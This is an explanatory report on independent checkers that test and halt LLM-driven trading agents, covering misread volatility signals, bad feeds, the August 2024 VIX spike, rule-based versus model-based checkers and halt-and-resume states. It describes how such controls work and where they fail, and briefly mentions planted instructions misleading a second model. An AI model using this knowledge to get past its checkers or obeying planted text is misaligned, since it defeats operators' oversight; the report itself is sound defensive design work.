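# Independent checkers that halt automated trading when market signals look wrong: design and failure modes

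## What a sanity-check evaluator is and which errors it looks for

A sanity-check evaluator, or checker, is a program or model that tests whether an automated trading agent has read its market information correctly, and that can block, halt or reverse the agent's trades when it has not. The trading agent is software that reads market information and places orders without a person approving each one. In many recent systems, a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, reads the information and makes the trading decisions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies in this area and describes the agent's work as a loop in which it takes in market information, stores past experience, reasons about what to do, trades, and adjusts to the result.

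Everything in that loop depends on signals, which are numbers or statements about the market that the agent acts on, such as prices or headlines. The data source that delivers a signal is called a feed. An agent can reason correctly from a wrong price and still lose money, so it makes sense to test the signal separately from the reasoning.

A checker can be a few lines of code, such as a rule that a price must be positive and less than a minute old. It can also be another language model that rereads the material the agent read. Its strongest response is usually a halt, which blocks all new orders from the agent, or all except those that reduce its risk.

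### One trade, from feed to fill

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a post from October 2025, documents in detail one trade from Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives. At 10:10 New York time on 19 October, the contest software sent Anthropic's Claude a page of data with the current bitcoin price of $107,982.50, recent prices, some technical indicators and the state of the account, then worth $10,258.87. Claude replied with a structured instruction to buy 0.62 bitcoin with 20-fold leverage, take profit at $111,000 and cut the loss at $106,361. It gave the sum at risk as $997. The software turned this into an order, and the exchange completed the trade at $108,026. The position was worth about $67,000, or six and a half times the account. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes,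 Claude checked fresh data 443 times and kept the position each time, until the price crossed the profit target and the position closed automatically.

A checker can stand at three points on this path.

A sanity-check evaluator can test the data feed before the agent reads it. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal LLM trading agent that ran for several weeks on a paper account, which uses real market prices but no real money. Its quote feed once delivered a previous closing price that was not a finite number. Code caught the value on arrival, which matters because later comparisons against such a value tend to fail silently.

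The checker can act as a gate that every order must pass before it reaches the broker or exchange. At this point it can examine the agent's output. In the bitcoin trade, a gate could have recomputed the sum at risk. Multiplying the distance from the current price to the stop by 0.62 gives about $1,005, close to the model's $997. The gate could also have checked the model's stated reasons against the feed, since Claude cited two indicators at 62.5 and 116.5 and the page showed 62.558 and 116.567. *StockBench* (2025), a test of LLM agents on stock trading, found that agents miscalculated share quantities and produced orders in the wrong format. Models with extended reasoning made fewer arithmetic errors but more formatting errors.

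A checker can also run after the fill and compare the agent's record of its trades with what actually happened. In Zhang's deployment, a broker once sent a reply that looked like a success but carried no order number. The system logged the order as submitted, and five one-time trading rules were used up on trades that never happened. No gate caught this; the operator found it by reading the journal. A checker this late in the path can only stop the next trade or attempt a rollback, for example by trading back out of the position.

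### Volatility and the VIX

Volatility is the typical size of price changes, usually stated as a yearly percentage. The best-known measure is the VIX, which the exchange operator Cboe computes from the prices of options on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. According to Cboe's *Volatility Index Methodology* (2025), the VIX measures the volatility investors expect over the next 30 days, and Cboe updates it about four times a minute.

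The period is 30 days but the unit is a year, and this is where a careless reader goes wrong. Cboe estimates the variance (the square of the volatility) for the coming 30 days, scales it up to a year, takes the square root and multiplies by 100:

VIX = 100 × √(30-day variance × 525,600 / 43,200)

The two large numbers are the minutes in a year and in 30 days. A VIX of 20 therefore means about 20% a year, not 20% over the next month.

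To get a daily figure, divide by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, roughly 252. The square root comes in because the variances of separate days add up if the days' returns are uncorrelated, so volatility grows with the square root of time:

20 / √252 ≈ 20 / 15.87 ≈ 1.26% a day

A VIX of 20, divided by √252 for the trading days in a year, gives a daily move of about 1.3%. If returns followed a bell curve, the S&P 500 would close within 1.3% of the previous day's close on about two days in three. Over 30 calendar days, the same VIX corresponds to a move of about 5.7%. Dividing by √365 instead of √252 gives 1.05% a day, so a checker and an agent that follow different conventions will disagree slightly even when neither has made a mistake.

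Mistaking daily volatility for yearly volatility can make a position about 16 times too large. Suppose an agent sizes its positions so that a typical day moves the account by 1%. If daily volatility is 1.26%, it should hold a position worth about 0.8 times the account. If it mistakes 1.26% for the yearly figure and converts it to a daily one, it gets 0.08% and, though it makes no further mistake, takes a position worth 12.6 times the account.

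### Four kinds of error

Suppose the VIX is really at 20, and an agent runs into a problem involving that value. Four different things might have gone wrong, and a check that catches one can be useless for another.

**Misreading** happens when the agent misinterprets what the feed delivers. It may take a value of 20 for a daily figure or for last week's value, or it may read a series backwards. The series "20, 17, 15, 14" describes a market growing more nervous if the newest value comes first, but an agent that reads it oldest-first will see a market calming down. In Nof1's early trials, several models read newest-first data as oldest-first even when the instructions stated the order. Reversing the list fixed the problem.

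Dates cause similar errors. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents 500 questions about company figures, using data from their employer, the vendor Daloopa. The best agent answered 90.8% correctly. Claude was 5.6 percentage points less accurate on companies outside the US, which Kim and Huang attribute to mismatched fiscal periods. The study tested looking up company accounts, so its rates don't apply to volatility readings, but mismatched dates plausibly cause errors there too.

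Zhang describes a unit error in a strategy file that capped a position's weight at "less than 12", meaning percent, but gave the target weight as the decimal 0.2. Every possible weight passed, so the risk limit had no effect until the agent's own nightly review found the fault. Unit errors can also occur after the values are read. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a test of LLM agents on investment research, has separate error codes for a scaling mistake during calculation and a correct result displayed in the wrong unit. A checker that looks only at the displayed number can't tell these apart.

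A **bad feed** delivers a wrong value, such as a VIX of 14 when the index is at 20, or an outdated one, such as an hour-old reading after the market has moved. Rereading the number won't help, because the agent read it correctly. The checker needs a second source, or at least a trustworthy timestamp.

Stale values can be hard to recognise because some feeds repeat values on purpose. When Cboe cannot calculate the VIX, it republishes the last value. It also filters sudden drops. Under the version of the filter that Cboe described in 2019, if a new value was at least 0.50 points below the last accepted one, Cboe republished the old value for up to two minutes. It did not filter rises. An unchanged VIX may therefore result from a dead connection, a quiet market or a filtered drop.

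Data can also go stale while the agent is deciding. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic LLM trading systems, reports that the widely used TradingAgents framework takes over four minutes to reach a decision. The VIX updates about 16 times in four minutes, so checking the feed when the agent starts does not establish that the data is still current when it decides.

**A number can be correct but misleading.** The feed matches the source and the agent reads it properly, but the number doesn't mean what it normally means. Cboe acknowledges that market conditions or technical failures sometimes widen option quotes, and that its VIX index can then reflect those quotes accurately without reflecting expected volatility. A checker couldn't detect this by comparing the number with a second copy of the VIX, because the two would match. It would need other data, such as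 the option quotes themselves or the recent movement of the S&P 500. A milder version of this error occurs when an agent trades the stock of a single small company and uses the VIX as its measure of risk, though the VIX describes 500 large companies.

The evaluator also looks for wrong conclusions. For example, an agent correctly notes that a VIX of 20 means moves of about 1.3% a day, then infers that the market will fall by 1.3% tomorrow. This does not follow, because volatility has no direction. Calculation errors belong here as well, although the taxonomy in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) separates them from retrieval errors and financial misinterpretation. The separation is useful because a checker can catch calculation errors by redoing the arithmetic, which might take three lines of code. Nof1 saw one model set a profit target "0.5%" above an entry price of 4,463.70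 and write down 4,477.47, when the right figure is about 4,486.

A sanity check cannot choose between two coherent judgements. In Zhang's deployment, the operator vetoed two of the agent's proposed strategy changes, both of which had passed every automatic check, because he believed that semiconductor stocks move in cycles and the agent's argument assumed otherwise. The further an error is from the raw number, the less a checker seems able to do about it.

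The four can overlap. Nof1's instructions at first used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, and the models behaved inconsistently until someone fixed the wording. This could be classed as a misreading by the models or a misleading label by the designers, but the fact that changing the wording solved the problem suggests the second.

### Two meanings of "anomalous"

Many checks look for anomalous readings, meaning values far outside the recent range or sudden jumps. These can come from bad data, but they can also be accurate when the market is under stress.

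The clearest example is an index of VIX futures (contracts on the future level of the VIX) published by S&P Dow Jones Indices. The index had a quality control called Auto Hold, which kept reporting the previous value if a new one crossed certain thresholds. On 5 February 2018 the VIX rose 115%. The SEC (2021), the US markets regulator, found that the index froze during parts of the period from 4:00 to 5:08 that afternoon while the futures kept moving. An investment product called XIV took its published indicative value from the index, so that value also froze, well above what the product was worth. Staff could have released the hold but did not. S&P Dow Jones Indices settled for $9 million without admitting or denying the findings, and its statement (2021) said the matter concerned certain values on a single business day.

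A check meant to catch bad data treated a correct reading as a fault and so produced bad data. A downstream test for sudden jumps would have missed the error because the index stayed steady.

The two meanings may also call for different responses. If the data are bad, the agent should stop using the feed and perhaps switch to another, but it may not need to change its existing positions. If the market is in stress, the feed is fine but the positions are at risk. The agent may then need to sell, which a halt on all orders would prevent. Zhang's gate allows for this in its value limits, which never block an order to close an option position, since closing reduces risk.

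Often the number alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. The data behind the bitcoin trade listed current volume as 5.495 and average volume as 5,047.135. Perhaps the measuring period had barely begun, the two figures used different units, the field was broken, or trading really had fallen that far. Claude didn't mention the discrepancy in its reasoning.

### What "independent" can mean

A checker can be separate from the agent in its data, code, model, operator, or power to stop trading, and it can easily be separate in some of these ways but not others.

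Separate data matters most when a feed is bad. A second model that read the frozen futures index in February 2018 would have agreed completely with the first. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in a simulated market, LLM traders of a single family pushed the price towards its fair value, and that their agreement limited distortion when their shared information was accurate. When the shared information is inaccurate, an operator can learn very little from the models' agreement.

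Using separate code for the agent and the checker guards against shared bugs. If both call the same conversion function, and it divides an annual volatility of 20% by 252 instead of by the square root of 252, both will get a daily volatility of 0.08% and the checker will not detect the error.

A separate model should help against misreading, but perhaps less than one would hope. Several models read Nof1's list backwards, and Nof1 suspects this habit is common to current LLMs. Newer models may no longer have it. Even so, the fact that two models come from different companies is only weak evidence that they make different mistakes.

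The operator is the person or team who sets the limits and responds to alarms. In Zhang's deployment, the operator was also the paper's first author, which Zhang lists as a limitation. Unlike a commentator, a checker can stop trading. Zhang's agent cannot approve its own proposals or bypass the order limits, because those limits are plain code. After large losses, an emergency rule stops the agent from revising its strategies without approval, but it does not stop trading.

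An exchange's circuit breaker is independent of the agent in all these respects, but its job is to pause trading for everyone when a price passes a set limit. The US Limit Up-Limit Down rule, for example, pauses a stock whose price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. The exchange cannot see what any agent read. An agent that misreads the VIX and buys sixteen times too much of a heavily traded stock may ruin its owner without moving the price enough to trigger the breaker. Only a checker that the firm or its broker runs can stop that order, though a firm's own checker cannot stop a crash that other people's agents cause.

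### Missed errors and false halts

A checker fails when it lets a wrong input, reading or order through (a missed error) or halts an agent that has made no error (a false halt).

Reducing false halts tends to increase missed faults, and vice versa. For example, a rule that halts the agent whenever the VIX rises by more than 50% in a day would have stopped it on 5 February 2018, even if it had read the VIX correctly. That is a false halt if the rule is meant to catch bad data, but arguably the right result if it is meant to stop trading in a stressed market. Raising the limit to 120% would allow trading that day, but it would also miss a feed fault that doubles the VIX from 20 to 40.

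## How a checker tests what the agent read

A checker can test a volatility reading in eight steps, starting with the message from the feed and ending with the agent's order. The tests come from published systems and standard statistics, but the sequence is this report's own. The first six steps test the feed and the last two test the agent, so a good feed can pass the first six even when the agent misreads it.

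### Testing the feed

The checker first saves the raw message and its time of arrival. Without that copy, nobody can tell later whether the feed was wrong or the agent misread it. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, a system of nine LLM agents that traded US stocks on a paper account for five months. Steward stores each agent's output with the exact input, so that code can run the same input again later. Its record holds the complete outputs of 1,632 model calls but the complete inputs for only 95% of them, so nobody can fully reconstruct what the agent read in the other 80 or so.

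The second test checks that each value has the right type and unit and is finite. A volatility message should contain a number, a unit from a fixed list and a time, and the checker rejects anything else, including infinity and "not a number". Steward applies such rules to its agents' reports. Some fields accept only listed values, while other rules connect fields. For example, a recommendation to trade must include an entry price and a stop (the price at which the system exits to limit its loss), with the stop below the entry price for a purchase and above it for a short sale.

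Designs handle malformed entries differently. Steward drops and logs the bad item and keeps the rest of the list. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which tests strategies that LLMs discover, describes an audit layer that rejects a faulty plan without trying to repair it. *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), whose agents invent formulas for ranking stocks, allows up to two model-assisted repairs when a formula fails its data-timing check. For a live volatility feed, rejection seems safer, because a repair program that receives 0.18 instead of a value near 18 would have to guess the unit, and such guesses cause these errors in the first place.

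The third test subtracts the time a value refers to from the current time. If the result is too large, the value is stale; if it is negative, the timestamp is wrong. In a backtest, which runs a strategy on past data, the usual danger is data that is too new, because an agent that can see tomorrow's prices will seem better than it is. The audit layer in *What survives honest evaluation?* therefore checks that the agent uses outside signals only after a publication delay. A live checker can compare timestamps in the same way to catch data that is too old.

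The checker also has to count repeated values. *Demystify the Surge in VIX* (Li and Askanazi, 2025) reports that before the US market opens, Cboe's filter can repeat a VIX value for up to five minutes instead of two. A checker that treats three unchanged minutes as a dead connection would be wrong fairly often in the early morning.

The checker should repeat the age test just before the order goes out, to catch values that have expired in the meantime. In Zhang's deployment, the operator's approval screen shows the current price and how far it has moved since the trigger. Steward does a similar check in code and skips a purchase if the planned entry price is more than 5% from the market price.

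The fourth test is for plausibility. A fixed range catches the absurd cases, such as a negative VIX. For sudden jumps within the range, Xia and colleagues include anomaly detection among the real-time controls for trading agents, and a standard way to do it is the robust score:

score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

Here x is the new value, and the median is the middle one of the recent values. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those values from their median. If the values follow a bell curve, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so the score is roughly the number of standard deviations x is from the median.

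Suppose the VIX readings are 17, 18, 18, 19 and then 180, because of a missing decimal point. The median of the five is 18. The distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 162, so the median distance, or MAD, is 1 and the last value scores 109. The conventional score, which uses the mean and the standard deviation, is only 1.8, because the faulty value raises the standard deviation to 72. With five values, the conventional score can never exceed 1.8, however wrong the last one is.

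The robust score fails when more than half of the recent values are identical, because the formula divides by the MAD, which is then zero. A feed that repeats values can cause this, so the code needs a minimum MAD. It also needs an alarm limit. Lowering the limit catches more errors but causes more false halts.

For the fifth test, the checker compares the value with a source of different origin. Two vendors that resell the same VIX don't count as separate sources. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rates trading systems and gives full marks for handling information only to those that record where each item came from and corroborate it with another source. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) instead has several language models gather and interpret information separately, and gives more weight to claims on which their words and numbers agree. This should help when one model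 invents a figure, but not when all of them read the same wrong one.

The sixth test recomputes the indicator from raw prices. For volatility, the checker takes the last n daily returns, r = ln(P today / P yesterday), where P is the closing price, and calculates

realised volatility = 100 × √( 252 / (n − 1) × Σ(r − r̄)² )

where r̄ is the average return and Σ adds up the n squared differences. Five closing prices of 100, 101, 100, 101 and 100 contain four returns of about 1% up or down, and the formula gives 18.2% a year. Li and colleagues have code compute volatility and trend from prices in this way, to give their agents a fixed point that doesn't depend on any model's account of the market.

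Realised volatility measures past price moves and the VIX measures expected ones, so the two can differ by several points without anything being wrong. But if one is about 100 times the other, that suggests someone confused percentages with fractions, and a ratio near 16 suggests someone used daily volatility instead of yearly.

Options make this test more important and harder to do. An option is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price up to a certain date. Its market price implies a level of volatility, and calculating that level requires a pricing model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, warn that agents accept such figures without recomputing them. In their example, a 30-day option to buy a stock is priced at a volatility of 80% before a scheduled event. If volatility then falls to 25%, the buyer loses money unless the stock rises by more than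 8.7%. An agent that never questioned the 80% could correctly predict that the stock would rise and still lose money.

### Testing the reading and the order

In the seventh test, the agent must enter the value, unit and time it used in separate fields, and code compares them with the saved message. Steward already requires its agents to fill in a field for every step of their reasoning. Feng and colleagues report that 99.9% of the numbers in that recorded reasoning are grounded in the agents' inputs. This is good evidence that agents in this system rarely invent numbers, but much weaker evidence that they understand them, because an agent can copy a number correctly and attach the wrong unit.

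An agent can also state the right value and then calculate with a different one. The eighth test checks for this by calculating the position size from the saved value and comparing it with the size of the agent's order.

Steward takes most of this arithmetic away from the agent. The agent names a stock and a target of at most 20% of the account, and code turns this into an order sized to lose no more than 0.5% of the account if the stop is hit. For example, with a stop 4% below the purchase price, the position can't exceed 12.5% of the account. If the agent misreads volatility, it can still pick a bad trade, but the code keeps the trade within these limits.

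A checker can't judge the risk of an options trade by its size alone and has to compute the worst-case loss from the complete order. Wang and Saxena describe a trade in which the agent sells one put (an option to sell) and buys another with a lower strike as protection. The most it can lose is $400 per contract. If it leaves out the protective put, the number of contracts sold and the view of the market stay the same, but the possible loss rises to $9,900.

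The checker must also test what the agent read independently of the agent. The broker tastytrade requires a dry run before each order that comes through its agent interface, but the same agent makes both calls within 60 seconds. Wang and Saxena point out that this shows only that the two calls are consistent. An agent that has misread the volatility will send the same bad order in both calls.

### An 18% volatility read as 0.18%

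Suppose a feed gives a stock's yearly volatility as 0.18, meaning 18%, but the agent reads it as 0.18%. The agent has $100,000 and is programmed to take a position that gains or loses about $100 on a typical day.

Correct reading: 18% / √252 = 1.134% a day, so the position is $100 / 0.01134 ≈ $8,800

Misreading: 0.18% / √252 = 0.01134% a day, so the position is $100 / 0.0001134 ≈ $882,000

The agent orders stock worth almost nine times its account. All six tests of the feed correctly pass. The message is fresh and well formed, 0.18 is normal for this stock, a second source agrees, and recomputing the value from prices gives about 18%.

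A simple version of the seventh test would miss this error, because the agent reports using 0.18 and that number is in the message. Code can detect the error only by comparing the units. The message gives 0.18 as a fraction, which is 18%, but the agent reported 0.18%.

A limit on position size would also stop this order, but it would miss the opposite mistake. If the feed delivers 18, meaning 18%, and the agent reads it as a fraction, the agent will size the order for 1,800% volatility and buy $88 of stock, which no upper limit would block. Recomputing the size from the saved value catches both mistakes.

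### The VIX before the US open on 5 August 2024

In this example, the feed worked and we assume the agent read it correctly. On 5 August 2024, with Japanese shares down 12%, the VIX rose by 180% to almost 66 before the US stock market opened. According to *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), this was the index's biggest one-day spike ever, to a level it had reached only in the crises of 2008 and March 2020. It fell rapidly once the market opened and ended the day around 39. BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024) gives the peak as 65.73, at 8:37 a.m. in New York.

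An agent that reads the VIX at 8:37 receives a finite number in the right unit, so the reading passes the second test. It would also pass the age test, but earlier that morning that test could have accepted an old value. Li and Askanazi report that at 3:15 a.m. Cboe first sent out the previous trading day's closing value, and that within 15 seconds the index was at 42. An agent that read the first message would have received Friday's close with a new timestamp.

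Rebuilding the index also revealed 12 moments before the open when the VIX could not be calculated and 262 when it had dropped far enough to trigger Cboe's filter. So nearly one in five updates between 3:15 and 9:15 should have been a repeated value.

The VIX reading of 65.73 fails the jump test by a wide margin. Before the open on the previous trading day, the VIX had stayed between 20 and 21.5. Values in a band that narrow have a MAD of at most 0.75, so the reading's robust score is at least 40, far above a common alarm limit of 3.5. But the closing value of 39 would also exceed that limit, with a score of at least 16 against the same baseline. The test can show that something extraordinary happened that morning, but not how much of the reading to believe.

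The second source, VIX futures, doesn't match the index either. The futures, which people trade, stayed below 35. BNN Bloomberg reports that the August contract rose by about 5 points while the index rose by 42, and that the gap between them reached 32 points before shrinking to 8 by the close. This doesn't prove the index wrong, because a future prices the VIX on a later date. Li and Askanazi interpret the gap to mean that futures traders expected the panic to pass within a month. However, Todorov and Vilkov found that the volatility implied by options with strikes near the current S&P 500 level also rose much less than the VIX, and those options have no such difference in dates.

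The next test is recomputation, which the VIX passes. Li and Askanazi applied Cboe's published method to the raw option quotes and got a series that largely matches the official one. The two series differ around 5 a.m., when at one point Li and Askanazi calculated 37.64 and Cboe published 41.33. They don't know why. Apart from that period, Cboe seems to have computed the index exactly as specified.

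The weakness is in the specification of the VIX formula, which uses quotes rather than completed trades. Dealers quote a bid, at which they will buy an option, and an ask, at which they will sell it, and the formula takes the midpoint. Todorov and Vilkov give the example of a put with a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15, so the midpoint is 10. If dealers are worried that everyone will want to buy, they might raise the bid to 10 and the ask to 30, which would double the midpoint to 20 without any trade taking place.

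The formula also weights each option by one over the square of its strike, which gives a lot of influence to puts with low strikes. These puts pay out only in a crash, and hardly anyone trades them at 8 in the morning. Bid-ask spreads were up to 10 times wider than on other days, and Todorov and Vilkov attribute about 86% of the spike to these puts. According to Li and Askanazi, the midpoint of one put with a strike of 3,500 rose from $0.70 on 2 August to $50.25 at the peak. They also checked whether the index had spiked because it included more puts with very low strikes than usual. It did include more, but puts with strikes below 2,800 added at most 6 points.

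The futures, the near-the-money options and the rapid fall after the open all suggest that the VIX's reading of 66 was much too high. BNN Bloomberg reported Cboe's view that the spike wasn't that surprising in a panicked market, and Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms* covers Cboe's response to the BIS analysis. Cboe is partly right, because some of the stress was real. Even 39 was about two-thirds above the previous close.

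The agent passes the last two tests because it correctly states the figure as 65.73% a year and sizes its position to match. Acting on that figure would have been expensive. An agent that keeps its daily risk constant would have sold 64% of its holdings, when it should have sold only 40%, based on a VIX of 39.

| Test | 18% read as 0.18% | VIX of 65.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the raw message | 0.18, fraction per year | 65.73, percent per year |
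| 2. Type, unit, finite value | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Age and repeated values | Pass | Pass at 8:37 |
| 4. Range and jump | Pass | Fail: score of 40 or more |
| 5. Second source | Pass | Fail: futures below 35 |
| 6. Recomputation | Pass | Pass, but from very wide quotes |
| 7. Stated value, unit and time | Fail: units differ | Pass |
| 8. Order fits the reading | Fail: 100 times too large | Pass |

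In the first case, the checker should block the order and leave the feed alone. In the second, the feed isn't broken and the agent hasn't made a mistake, so the checker needs a subtler response. A checker that recomputes the VIX already has the option quotes, so it can also measure their spreads. For some of the low-strike puts, the spread was more than 80% of the midpoint, compared with an average of about 25% on other days. When spreads are too wide, the checker could mark the VIX as unreliable until trading picks up, and the agent could use the futures to size its positions in the meantime. The Auto Hold control that froze the VIX futures index in February 2018 effectively applied only the fourth test.

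### Rules or a second model

Ordinary code can run every test above when the signals are numbers, but news is harder to check. Code can check who published a headline, when, and whether another outlet has the same story. Steward's code also discards any event from its news agent whose keywords and stock symbols appear neither in the source text nor in the earlier record, which makes it hard for the agent to report something its sources don't contain. But if the agent read "merger talks have ended" as "the merger is complete", the event would still pass, because its keywords do appear in the source. A second language model has a decent chance of catching that error.

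*Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* uses a second model to catch a similar kind of error. Its agents submit each formula with a written rationale. After code has rejected malformed formulas and those that use future data, a model called the Alignment Checker traces each remaining formula line by line and judges whether it does what the rationale describes. For example, a rationale might favour low-volatility stocks while the formula ranks the most volatile ones highest. Such a formula is valid and runs without errors, so a structural rule would not catch it. The Alignment Checker rejects a formula only at high confidence, which should mean fewer false rejections but more missed errors.

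A second model can compare meanings, but the first advantage of rules is speed. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* timed five complete runs of TradingAgents with the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning. The median decision time was four minutes, which is therefore a lower bound. The same review puts typical reaction times at about 10 seconds for daily trading, 1 second for trading within the day and under a tenth of a millisecond for the fastest firms. In August 2024, the VIX reached 42 in 15 seconds.

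This comparison somewhat overstates the delay from a second model used only as a checker. The four minutes cover a team of models that analyse and debate a trade, and one model with one narrow question should answer far sooner. Some agents can also tolerate a delay. Steward opens new positions only in its morning session, which may last up to 20 minutes, so a few extra seconds hardly matter.

Rules also return the same verdict whenever the message and settings are the same, so an operator can replay last month's data to see what the checker would have done. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* offers a rough measure of how far a model falls short of this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited the code of seven trading systems three times, and the three runs agreed on 195 of 231 detailed judgements, or 84.4%. Agreement would probably be higher on market readings, because auditing code is messier than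 checking whether 0.18 is a fraction. Still, a gate that occasionally returns different verdicts on identical inputs is difficult to test.

Zhang puts hard limits in code mainly because persuasion cannot change a rule's result. A second model, by contrast, reads text that can mislead it or contain planted instructions. Steward reduces this risk by showing raw headlines and company filings only to the two agents that analyse them. The agent that chooses positions sees their structured reports and a briefing.

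There isn't much evidence that a second model improves trading results. Li and colleagues added a separate LLM risk manager to a trading agent and found no systematic benefit, because it mostly behaved like the trader it was supposed to supervise. They removed it from their later experiments. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model long since surpassed, on three stocks over one quarter. A checker that prevents one disastrous misreading every few years could easily show no benefit in three months of returns and losses. The result still fits the worry that two models will tend to make the same mistakes.

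A language model can also help write the rules, for example by turning a firm's written risk policy into code. Xia and colleagues caution that this brings the model's variability into a layer that should be predictable, and recommend validating the code against a fixed set of test cases. Once the code has passed, the model has no further part in the decision.

Steward uses both kinds of checker in sequence. The rules run first and reject, for example, any purchase that would take a position above 20% of the account or a sector above 40%, and all purchases after a daily loss of 3%. An LLM Risk Manager then examines the remaining plans. It can reject a plan or scale it down, but it can't approve anything the rules have blocked. It also fails closed, so Steward rejects the plan if the model doesn't respond or returns an invalid answer. At worst, the Risk Manager can stop a good trade or miss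 a bad one that the rules also missed.

Xia and colleagues instead propose a "Gating Layer" of deterministic rules that stops trading within a millisecond, and a separate "Explanation Layer" in which an LLM works out the cause more slowly. They want builders to disclose each trigger's time limit and false-alarm rate. On 5 August 2024, a gate like this could have blocked new positions seconds after 3:15, while the model spent several minutes reviewing the news from Tokyo, the futures prices and the option spreads. Steward's arrangement is better suited to an agent that trades once a day, which has time to consult a second model before every order. An agent that trades every second has to rely on the rules to stop it, and the model's explanation can only help determine what happens after the halt.

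## How trading is halted, resumed and reversed

A halt that can only be on or off can do harm, because an agent barred from all trading cannot sell what it already holds. A more careful design has four states and a fixed rule for each move between them. The names of the states differ between systems, and the table shows one workable arrangement.

| State | What the gate blocks | What puts the agent there | Who or what moves it on |
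|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Orders that fail a check | The end of a recovery | The checker, on an alarm |
| Restricted | All orders that add risk | A doubtful signal | The checker, once the signal has stayed good for a set time |
| Halted | All the agent's orders; the checker also cancels open ones | A wrong order, a loss limit, or records that disagree with the broker's | A named person |
| Recovering | Orders above reduced limits | A person's decision to restart | A named person, after a run of correct trades |

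The VIX reading of 65.73 in August 2024 warrants the restricted state, because the signal was doubtful but the agent was working. The agent that read 18% as 0.18% should be put in the halted state, because it would probably make the same mistake on its next order.

The recovering state exists because a repair may not have worked. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rates recovery after a shock separately from reacting to it and containing the loss. The reduced limits could be modelled on the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, which is the main EU rule for firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must limit how many instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many venues it uses. A recovering agent could restart under similar limits, with one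 stock and small orders.

### Orders that reduce risk

The restricted state still allows orders that reduce risk because, as Zhang writes, "a gate that can trap the operator in a position is itself a hazard."

The code then needs a definition of reducing risk. For a single stock, let q be the number of shares held and d the order, negative for a sale. The order reduces risk if

|q + d| < |q|, and q + d is zero or has the same sign as q

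An agent with 10,000 shares may sell 4,000 but not 15,000, which would leave it owing 5,000. Two separate orders to sell 10,000 would each pass the test but together leave it owing 10,000, so q has to include orders that are still open. RTS 6 similarly requires its own limits to count every order as soon as the firm sends it.

The formula doesn't work for options. In Wang and Saxena's example, selling the protective put would close a position but raise the possible loss from $400 to $9,900 per contract, so the gate has to compare the worst-case loss before and after the order. Because the formula tests one instrument at a time, it can also reject a hedge, such as a new short position in index futures that lowers the risk of the whole account.

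The exemption also lets the agent sell too much by mistake. An agent that trusted the VIX reading of 65.73 would have sold 64% of its holdings, and every sale would have counted as reducing risk. An hourly limit on sales would make these errors smaller, but it would also slow exits when the danger is real.

### When to resume, and who decides

Suppose the agent may not buy while the VIX is above 30, and the index reads 29, 31, 29, 31, 27 and 24. With 30 as the only threshold, the checker restricts the agent twice and releases it twice. If it restricts above 30 and releases below 25, it does each once. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute. Without the gap, an agent can cancel and resend its orders several times a minute and lose its place in the exchange's queue each time. The drawback is that the agent still can't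 buy when the index falls to 27, even if the market has settled.

A checker that uses the robust score can also end a halt by accident. If the feed keeps delivering 180 instead of 18, the median becomes 180 once three of the last five readings are wrong. The checker then treats the fault as normal and would flag a correct reading of 18. It should therefore freeze its baseline when the halt begins. But if the market really has moved to a new level, a checker with a frozen baseline will keep flagging correct readings and the halt will never end.

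Loss limits can have the same effect. Suppose a rule halts the agent and sells everything when the account falls 10% below its peak, and lets trading resume when the account is within 5% of the peak. An account that falls from $100,000 to $90,000 then holds only cash, which would have to grow by 5.6%, to $95,000, without any trades before trading could resume, so someone has to reset the peak by hand. Zhang's emergency rule for large losses also stays in force until a person resets it.

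Manual resets fail when people forget them. In Zhang's system, a one-time rule that has fired must be re-armed by hand, and the code monitors only strategies marked as active. At one point all four live strategies were in draft status for days, so their stop-losses never worked, while every screen showed them as normal. No gate could have caught this fault, because there were no orders to check. Zhang then added a permanent "not monitored" badge and a line showing when the last check ran.

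The person who resumes trading shouldn't be the one who most wants to trade. RTS 6 requires a limit on how many times a strategy can run. When the strategy reaches the limit, the system shuts off until a designated staff member turns it back on. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the exception must be temporary and cover one specific trade, and risk management must verify it and a designated person must approve it.

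ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A trader may override a soft block, ideally by re-entering the order, but may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. The trader also may not split the order to get around a hard block. For an LLM agent, this implies that nothing the model writes should be able to lift a hard block.

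### When the checker itself breaks

A checker can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. When that happens, trading stops if the checker fails closed, and continues without the checker if it fails open.

When a checker breaks, failing closed (blocking orders) is usually the less expensive mistake for new positions. An hour's outage costs whatever the agent would have earned in that hour, while an unchecked agent can lose as much as its remaining limits allow. For exits, blocking orders can be the more expensive mistake. Claude's bitcoin position in Alpha Arena was six and a half times the size of its account, so each 1% fall in the price would have cost about 6.5% of the account, and a broken checker that blocked the sale could have been ruinous. The sensible compromise is to fail closed for orders that add risk and keep a second, much simpler path for orders that reduce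 it.

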